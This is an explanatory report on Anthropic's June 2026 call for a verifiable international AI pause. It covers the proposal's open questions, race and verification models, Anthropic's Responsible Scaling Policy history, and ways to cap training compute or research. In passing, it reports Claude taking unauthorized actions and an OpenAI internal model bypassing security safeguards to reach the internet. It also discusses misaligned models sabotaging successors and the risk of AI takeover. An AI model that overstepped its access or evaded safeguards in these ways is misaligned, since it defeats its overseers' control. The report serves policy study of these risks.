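# Design of the international AI pause mechanism that Anthropic proposed in June 2026

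## What Anthropic proposed and what it left open

An international AI pause mechanism would let the companies building the most advanced AI in several countries temporarily stop or slow that work at the same time and check that the others had done the same. No such mechanism exists. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argued that the world should have one and said it would expect to use it.

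Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026, makes its argument about a pause in the last five paragraphs. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Favaro leads the Anthropic Institute, which Quartz described as the company's research arm. Most of the essay deals with the growing share of AI research that AI systems now do. Favaro and Clark set out what a credible pause would require and named some questions that somebody would have to answer first, but they did not offer a design.

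### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies able to build them. In a training run, these companies use thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts its training data well. The first stage, pre-training, uses a vast body of text. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

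Compute is the amount of computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It matters to a pause because chips and electricity are easier to measure than ideas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for legislation dated 10 June 2026, sets one of its thresholds at a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to do that much work, and ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would need less than twelve days.

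Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Researchers have not finished that work, and one purpose of a pause would be to give them time.

Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. They write that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing the code, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results). Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and can run an experiment once somebody has specified it, but people still choose most of the experiments. Favaro and Clark consider it unlikely that progress will stall at this point. They think AI companies are heading towards having machines do most of the development while people set its direction.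 A further possibility is that models build their successors unaided, so that the speed of progress depends only on compute and rare alignment faults compound across generations until people lose control. A month before the essay, Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### The argument of the essay's last five paragraphs

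Favaro and Clark write that slowing AI would probably be good if it could be done effectively, because it would give people time to deal with the consequences. But if a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up, they write, everyone might end up less safe. They therefore argue that the world would be better off with an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up. That purpose is broad. Alignment research might catch up in a year while legislatures and labour markets do not, and Favaro and Clark do not rank the two.

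Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. It names no country. The summary that accompanied CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) attributed to Anthropic the phrase "most notably the US and China", which is a fair guess at what Anthropic meant but does not appear in the proposal's closing section. "The same conditions" could mean the same date or the same level of capability. Stopping on the same date would preserve the leader's lead, whereas stopping at the same level of capability would make the leader stop first and let the others catch up before they stopped too. A company's view of the two arrangements would depend a good deal on whether it was ahead.

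Each laboratory must also be able to verify that the others have stopped. Verification means procedures that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules. Favaro and Clark distinguish it from detectability, the lower standard of whether anyone would notice a violation, and they think AI does badly even on that standard, for three reasons. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. The inputs are general-purpose, so the chips in a data centre could be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The temptation to cheat is also very large, because a developer that carries on while the others wait could take the lead.

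The essay separately requires that the systems for a slowdown ensure that a bad actor could not use it "to jump ahead in secret". Checking participants covers part of this, because a laboratory might sign and then cheat. But a laboratory or state that never signs has no obligation to accept inspections. A mechanism would need some way to find such outsiders, or at least some confidence that they are too far behind to benefit, and the essay doesn't propose how to achieve either.

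Favaro and Clark do not think any of this is impossible in principle. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. But the equipment and trust behind such regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark say the world does not have decades this time. The treaty was also an easier case because it was between two governments and covered objects they owned, whereas the essay concerns an agreement among private companies under several governments.

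### How firm Anthropic's own commitment is

Anthropic's commitment about its own conduct is one sentence long. Favaro and Clark write that if the verification systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. "We" must mean the company here, since Anthropic trains the models.

This commitment is conditional and soft. "We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. Somebody must first build the systems, and rivals must then act in a way that those systems can confirm. Because the sentence offers "slow down" and "pause" as alternatives, Anthropic could honour it by doing the milder of the two. The sentence also does not specify how many rivals would have to move, how close to the frontier a developer must be to count, or who would decide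 whether the evidence was good enough. The commitment is valuable mostly because it is public. If a working system existed and the other leading developers stopped, Anthropic would find it hard to explain why it was carrying on.

Anthropic had taken a conditional approach before. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to contain a pause commitment of its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, records that version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a developer that keeps them alone may fall behind. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, though it also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections. The June sentence brings the pause back as something Anthropic would do together with other developers.

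### Two common misreadings

Many people learned of the essay through news coverage that overstated its proposal. CNA's headline said that Anthropic was calling for a pause of global AI development. In Fortune, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote on the day of publication that Anthropic wanted the top laboratories to consider "slamming on the brakes". The Irish Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), was accurate because it included the word "plan". Scientific American was also accurate, writing that frontier companies should be ready to slow down.

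Favaro and Clark asked for a capacity that does not yet exist. Their closing section does not ask any company, including their own, to stop now. That matched Anthropic's position at the time. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had argued that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause so long as it followed its own safety guardrails. Favaro and Clark do say that a slowdown that worked would probably be good, so headlines suggesting that they wanted a pause now had some basis. Recursive self-improvement worries them most, but they list the trigger for a pause among the things a credible pause still has to specify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* makes a smaller error by presenting recursive self-improvement as the trigger that Anthropic names.

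The other misreading treats the essay and the policy package that Anthropic released six days later, on 10 June, as one proposal. The package asks for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic wrote it mainly for the US federal government, and it does not ask for a pause. The blocking power would apply to the deployment of a finished model, while the pause in the June essay concerns development. Anthropic again referred to deployment in July, in a statement about its donation to the political group Public First Action, where it wrote of a way to "slow or block the deployment" of dangerous models. If deployment means release to customers, a company could fully comply with such a law while using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the situation the essay is about.

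A third text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), often comes up in the same discussions. In this statement, published on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed it, as Willison (2026) noted. The signatories, who also include staff of rival companies, made the request on their own behalf.

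| Text | What it asks for | From whom | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay, 4 June | An option to slow or pause frontier AI development, with the means to verify it | Frontier developers in several countries, with help from policymakers, researchers and civil society | A belief that the option would be good; an expectation, on two conditions, that Anthropic would use it |
| Anthropic's policy package, 10 June | Legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, with civil penalties; duties to test, disclose and secure models | Mainly the US federal government | A direct request for legislation; no request for a pause |
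| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | An international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | A direct request from individual employees; no commitment by any company |

### The decisions left open

Favaro and Clark name three decisions in a single sentence and make none of them.

1. What triggers the pause. This could be a measurement, such as a model's score on some test of research ability, or a decision by people with the authority to take it.
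2. What lifts it. The essay gives the pause a purpose, letting society and alignment research keep up, but no sign by which anyone could tell that they had.
3. Who adjudicates. Somebody has to rule on whether the trigger has occurred, whether a party has cheated and whether the pause may end.

The trigger, the adjudicator and the exit condition are hard to settle separately. Suppose that three laboratories agree to stop once AI research no longer needs people. The leading laboratory then finds that its newest model has designed and trained a small successor, with two human interventions in a month. The adjudicator would have to decide whether two interventions are few enough, but it will only hear of the case if the laboratory reports it, and that laboratory has the most to lose by reporting. Suppose also that, six months into the pause, alignment researchers at one laboratory say they have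 caught up, and those at another disagree. An exit condition that relies on the laboratories' own judgement would not resolve that disagreement, so how strong the adjudicator has to be depends partly on the exit condition.

The essay also does not define which activities "frontier AI development" covers. A pause could apply to pre-training alone, or also to later training, experiments, or the use of unreleased models inside the company. The essay is also unclear about whether the parties would be companies or states. Favaro and Clark write about laboratories agreeing and developers verifying each other, and they mention governments mainly as facing hard choices under pressure. They do not discuss whether competition law would allow rival companies to agree to hold back their products.

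### What Anthropic promised to prepare, and what had appeared by December

The essay's language is firmer on preparation than on pausing. Favaro and Clark write that the Anthropic Institute "will conduct research" with others and help build the systems a credible slowdown would need. "In the coming months" it would organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies about the essay's open questions, especially full recursive self-improvement and better options for coordination, and publish the results.

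The Institute had started on some of these questions before the essay. When it introduced the Institute, Anthropic asked who should know if recursive self-improvement begins, and how to govern such systems. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, the research agenda that Anthropic (2026) released on 7 May, asks where people could intervene to slow an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, and whether governments or companies should hold that power. It proposes a "fire drill" to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions during an intelligence explosion. It also asks how to measure the overall speed of AI research so that the figures could serve as an early warning, and what a crisis hotline for AI might look like if it connected companies as well as states. Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to inform the Long-Term Benefit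 Trust, which oversees whether the company keeps to its mission. Answers to the agenda's questions would supply a good part of a trigger and some of an adjudicator, but the questions were still open in May.

By early December 2026 no published results of the promised conversations had come to light, nor any public record that they had taken place. At the start of that month Anthropic's *Research* index listed the company's work under seven headings, none of which was verification or international coordination. The latest entries in its *Announcements*, up to 10 November, concerned its stock-market flotation, new models and a science programme. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because talks between rival companies and governments may well be private, and a study of verification could sit under another heading. But Anthropic promised to publish, and six months is a fair reading of "the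 coming months".

The July statement and a comment by John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also suggest that no design was circulating among AI laboratories. The statement's signatories declared that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to pace the frontier. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison counted 1,324 on 2 August. Schulman added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

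Anthropic's public position continued to change after June. By September, Axios reported, the company wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. That wording is more urgent than June's "option" and does not include the word "pause". Later that month Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In November its chief executive called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slower pace (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His view is hard to reconcile with an essay in which Anthropic says it would expect to pause if others did. At the end of November, with no mechanism in place, the company postponed pre-training its next model until at least January because of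 safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

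## Deciding whether to stop alone or only together

Any company at the frontier could stop work tomorrow without anyone's permission. In its June essay Anthropic accepts that a pause by one laboratory is "achievable immediately", but argues that it would accomplish much less than a joint pause. The argument takes only a few lines and has three premises:

1. When the leading laboratory stops, another takes the lead.
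2. The developers who catch up may be less cautious than the one that stopped.
3. One company's pause would not start the wider deliberation that Favaro and Clark think is missing.

If all three hold, a lone pause could leave everyone less safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February, had also argued that responsible developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research.

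The first premise is nearly true by definition, at least for a leading company. The other two are factual claims about how rivals and governments would behave, and much of the argument depends on them.

### When a lone pause lowers the risk

Suppose a cautious company leads, one rival follows, and whoever first builds a very powerful system exposes the world to some chance of catastrophe. Let c be that chance if the cautious company gets there first without pausing, and c′ the lower chance if it gets there first after pausing to work on safety. Let r be the chance if the rival gets there first. Let a be the probability that the rival gets there first if the cautious company does not pause, and a′ the probability if it does.

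Without a pause, the total risk is (1 − a)c + ar. With a lone pause it is (1 − a′)c′ + a′r. The pause therefore lowers the total only if

(1 − a′)(c − c′) > (a′ − a)(r − c).

The left side is the safety gained by pausing, which counts only if the leader still finishes first. The right side is the extra danger from the rival finishing first more often. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances. In every row, the leader's risk falls from 0.10 to 0.05 if it pauses, and the rival has a 0.2 chance of finishing first if the leader doesn't pause.

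| Case | Rival's chance of being first after the pause | Total risk without the pause | Total risk with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, rival's risk 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| Short lead, rival's risk 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Short lead, rival's risk 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Short lead, rival's risk falls from 0.20 to 0.15 because of the pause | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.100 |

If the rival is twice as dangerous as the leader, the pause helps as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below about 47%. If the pause cut the leader's risk only to 0.08, that limit would drop to about 33%. If the rival were no more dangerous than the leader, any pause that reduced the leader's risk would help, however short the lead.

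The last row tests the third premise. A lone pause might frighten a government into acting or shame a rival into testing more, which would lower the rival's risk too. In the short-lead case, that risk would need to fall only from 0.20 to 0.19 for the pause to do no harm. Anthropic's argument is therefore quite sensitive to its claim that nobody else would respond, and Favaro and Clark give no evidence for that claim. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped its earlier pause commitment, GovAI argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the risks were serious, and could have galvanised others to act.

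The calculation also makes the case for continuing look stronger than it is, because it assumes that only the first system matters. If the second company can also cause a catastrophe, finishing first protects people only if the winner can use its lead to prevent that.

### How long the lead is

The best current estimates compare closed models, which customers use through their developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six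 to seven months in cybersecurity.

If progress continued at the same speed, a free Chinese model would catch up with a leader that stopped alone for three months. But these estimates compare released models, so they understate the lead of any company with a stronger unreleased model. They also leave out the gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which determine who takes the lead when one of them stops.

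This matters because the nearest rivals are probably not the least cautious ones. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, it noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. If those companies are about as careful as Anthropic, a pause that gave one of them the lead would add little danger. The reckless developer in the argument is further behind, and would not take the lead just because one leading company stopped while the others kept working. Such developers do exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few organisations on any such list could afford to train a frontier model.

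A leader's pause may also slow its followers. Amodei wrote in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which he presented as a tension in Anthropic's strategy. If he is right, pausing should remove some of that acceleration, and a rival's chance of winning would rise by less than the number of months lost suggests.

### What a lead buys in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models this kind of race, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is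 "enmity" and ranges from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the second-place team's position determines the leader's choice. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s.

- To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it.
- If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
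- The second team stops competing when the two are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e.

So the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 equals 30% of what a team would gain by abandoning every precaution. At full enmity, a leader with that lead can maintain a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

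Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams the chances are 80% and 83%. This does not necessarily count against a mechanism that depends on transparency, because the finding concerns information about how capable the teams are, while a pause needs information about what they are doing. The teams in the model also choose their safety levels once, at the same moment, so none of them can promise to hold back for as long as the others do, a possibility that later work has taken up.

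### When verification makes restraint stable

This table shows how inspections can change the payoffs for two companies that each choose to pause or race. The numbers are again illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the company concerned. In the right-hand column, inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a company that races in secret, and if they do, they catch it early enough for the other to resume work and lose nothing by having waited.

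| Choices | Payoffs without verification | Payoffs with an 80% chance of prompt detection |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other pauses | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1.6 for the racer, 0.8 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

Without verification, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A company does better by racing whether the other pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 each instead of 3. With verification, a company that cheats on a pausing partner expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping to the pause, so a mutual pause is stable.

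In general, the chance of detection must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating unnoticed, R the payoff from a joint pause and P the payoff from a joint race. Here the minimum is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one in three. It rises quickly as T increases. If cheating unnoticed were worth 20, inspectors would have to catch about nine cheats in ten.

Verification fails if detection comes too late. For example, if a cheat keeps a head start worth 3.5 even after inspectors catch it, cheating beats a joint pause at any detection rate. Verification also fails if one company thinks the danger is so small that it would do better in a race than in a joint pause, because that company has no reason to want an agreement. And two companies that trust each other's inspectors completely may still be racing a third that never signed.

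Racing remains stable even when restraint is also stable. In the right-hand column, a company that expects the other to race does better by racing too (1 against 0.8). Verification makes it possible to sustain a joint pause, but each company still needs a reason to believe that the others will join.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that the pro-racing view has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the lone racer's payoff in the table might be 2 rather than 4. A joint pause would then be stable without inspectors, though a company that expected its rival to race might still race too.

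### What delay and distrust do to a joint pause

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and try to explain why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

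In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good, and every further step at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm compares how fast more development raises its future profits with how fast it adds to the danger of losing them all. While the profits grow faster than the danger, the firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the danger grows faster, it wants to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, the race never goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and follow.

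If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. With fast enough detection, both firms always stop eventually, and how far they overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every outcome of the model is a race to disaster. When trust is high, two sensible firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and faster detection can at first make things worse because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Anthropic's conditional commitment has the same weakness. If every company promises to slow down only once the others verifiably have, all of them can keep their promise while nobody slows down. A working agreement would need a common start date or a company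 willing to go first.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the top speed of capabilities, and there is a risk of disaster only while capabilities are ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, both hold back, and in a middle range either outcome is possible. Suppose that joint racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed of capabilities. Two firms that start level then prefer joint restraint to a joint race only if racing carries a disaster risk above 10% a year. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. According to the paper, firms that also counted the harm to society would hold back more readily.

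When restraint does hold, a firm with a lead races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses unilaterally until safety research or its rival catches up. A purely selfish leader chooses this pause. Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its internal models for a while before releasing them can cheat and build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

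Behaviour in the laboratory fits these models fairly well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper traces unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and the participants' appetite for risk. The participants were not running companies, so the experiment is better evidence that the fear exists than of how strong it is among chief executives.

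### Anthropic's own promise to stop, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic once committed to stopping alone. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections they required. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it became able to build models before it could put the required protections in place.

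Under this procedure, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, and at least every three months. It would set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety margin. If a model triggered a test before the next level's protections were ready, the company would stop training and analyse the danger. If the model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

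A footnote in the first version addressed the argument that the June essay now makes. Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. GovAI records that the second version widened this exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. The promise therefore already depended on what rivals did when version 3.0 removed it in February 2026.

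Three narrower commitments about competitors replaced it. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What version 3.0 commits Anthropic to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
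| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first row commits Anthropic to pausing alone, which the June essay doesn't mention. It is also the row least likely to apply while rivals are only months behind. Anthropic thought a close competitor with weak protections was likely enough to prepare for, but none of the rows covers that situation, and the policy requires no delay in it. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though the clarification doesn't require it to.

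Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. In its February announcement, Anthropic also wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that government action had been slow, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest security measures. GovAI adds that a company that must stop when it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. An agreement among all the laboratories would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but the tests would still be ambiguous and the laboratories would still be reluctant to report crossing a threshold.

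Reactions to the change were divided. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. GovAI's writers had already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. Both reactions make a voluntary promise less valuable. A rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's conditional commitment has to consider that the company rewrote an earlier one before it came due.

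### Objections and replies

Every company in the race can make Anthropic's argument. If two companies each put their own risk at 0.10 and the other's at 0.20, both will conclude that it is responsible to keep going, and at least one of them will be wrong. To address this, Anthropic's policy requires it to publish how it compares with competitors if it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing high risk and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little. When that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. Disclosure lets outsiders see when Anthropic uses this excuse, but Anthropic still does most of the judging, which GovAI likens to a company grading its own homework. GovAI also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation. Anthropic partly did this in June, when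 it asked for a government power to block deployments.

Critics can also point out that a leader can slow down and stay in first place by giving up only part of its lead. The 2013 race model, the second Fudenberg and Koh paper and the first row of Anthropic's own competitor commitments all describe a leader doing so. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and in November the company postponed pre-training its next model. He still rejects stopping altogether because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He writes that the company would stop if it ever came to doubt that AI could be built safely. This promise is stronger than the June commitment because it doesn't depend on what rivals do, although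 only Anthropic would decide when it applied.

Other critics distrust the timing. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, made its call just as it prepared to go public. The Miami Herald wrote that the company's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar". A warning that a company's product may soon improve itself also advertises that product to investors, and limits on development could protect the leading companies. These suspicions don't show that Anthropic's argument is wrong, but they do suggest giving little weight to a commitment that costs the company nothing until someone else builds a verification system, and more to any pause or delay that costs it money now.

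Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appealed to the staff who would have to carry out a pause. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged those who are safety-minded to quit. His appeal challenges the assumption that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead, since a company stays careful only while careful people work there. If they leave and the company carries on, it becomes closer to its rivals in risk and has less reason to refuse to pause alone. Amodei instead uses the hiring of such people to influence other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

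## Choosing what the pause would restrict

Companies that agree to pause together must also agree on what to pause. Frontier development is a cycle in which researchers run experiments to find better methods, the company trains a large model with those methods, and its staff use the model for the next round of experiments. The company also releases a version of the model to customers at some point in the cycle. A mechanism could limit any of these activities or the speed of the whole cycle, but each option would allow some work to continue.

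| What stops or slows | Main risk it addresses | What carries on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of new models | Misuse by customers | Training, research and internal use | Lost revenue, and a public that knows less about what the best models can do |
| Large training runs | The sudden arrival of much more capable models | Experiments, better algorithms, smaller runs | Later products |
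| Capabilities research | AI progress outrunning safety work | Sales, safety research, a smaller research programme | Slower improvement of products; intrusive audits |
| Internal use of a new model to build the next one | Runaway self-improvement; a misaligned model sabotaging its successor | Research with older models, training, release | Researchers work with weaker tools |
| The overall rate of progress | All of these | Anything that stays within the limit | Everyone must trust one measure of capability or risk |

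In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts the possible measures into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates stop a company from going further until it clears them, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He would combine them in sequence. He expects that if nobody works out the details beforehand, frightened politicians will choose something blunt, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

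### Releases and large training runs

A halt on release protects people from what customers might do with a new model, and gives software makers time to fix weaknesses that the model could find. It does not stop recursive self-improvement, because a company can still use the unreleased model to build its next one, and the chips that would have served customers become available for research. It also does little to prevent accidents inside the company. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

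A limit on large training runs acts earlier. Its simplest form is a fixed cap on the FLOP any one run may use. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China built on such a cap. He points out that even a cap below the compute companies commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models.

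If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a given result takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. After two years, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would permit a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years earlier. The table shows how much this figure depends on the yearly rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a cap of 10²⁶ permits after one year | After two years | Time until the cap is ten times weaker |
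|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 1 year |

These rates are illustrative, and past rates may well be too low for the next two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building AI. If that continues, the cap will weaken faster each year.

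At the threefold rate, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years to hold capabilities constant. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the original cap, but only 13 days to reach the reduced one. Short runs are easier to hide and more developers can afford them, so inspectors would have more places to look. Finke's treaty would instead raise the cap in steps as conditions are met, which would add to the loosening that better algorithms already cause.

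A cap on single runs also needs a rule for adding runs together. Otherwise a developer could train a model up to the cap and then improve it through later runs that each stay below the cap.

### Research and the compute that feeds it

Limits on research slow the efficiency gains themselves. The most detailed scheme of this kind began with the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals that this forecasting group published the week after the July open letter. It gives the US government four options:

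1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. Companies could, for example, have to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for capabilities research.
3. A rule that companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. The group would choose either this or the minimum shares.
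4. A ceiling on the risk each company imposes, as estimated by outside assessors.

The first option would stop frontier training but let companies earn money, so it would cost less than switching off the chips. The AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap. Companies might stockpile training data for later, and their staff could still find more efficient ways to run models.

The second option includes a publication rule because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator who knows less than the company can't easily tell safety work from capabilities work. If the company has to publish the code and results, it bears the full expense of any capabilities work it does under this option but shares the benefit with its competitors. However, a company may keep its best code out of experiments that it must publish, which makes the safety research less relevant. The group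 therefore suggests starting at about 5% of compute, with some exceptions for sensitive code, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

In November two of its members, Larsen and Dean, proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then cut the share that goes to capabilities research. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from about two-thirds to a fifth, while the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to a half. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable regime in place.

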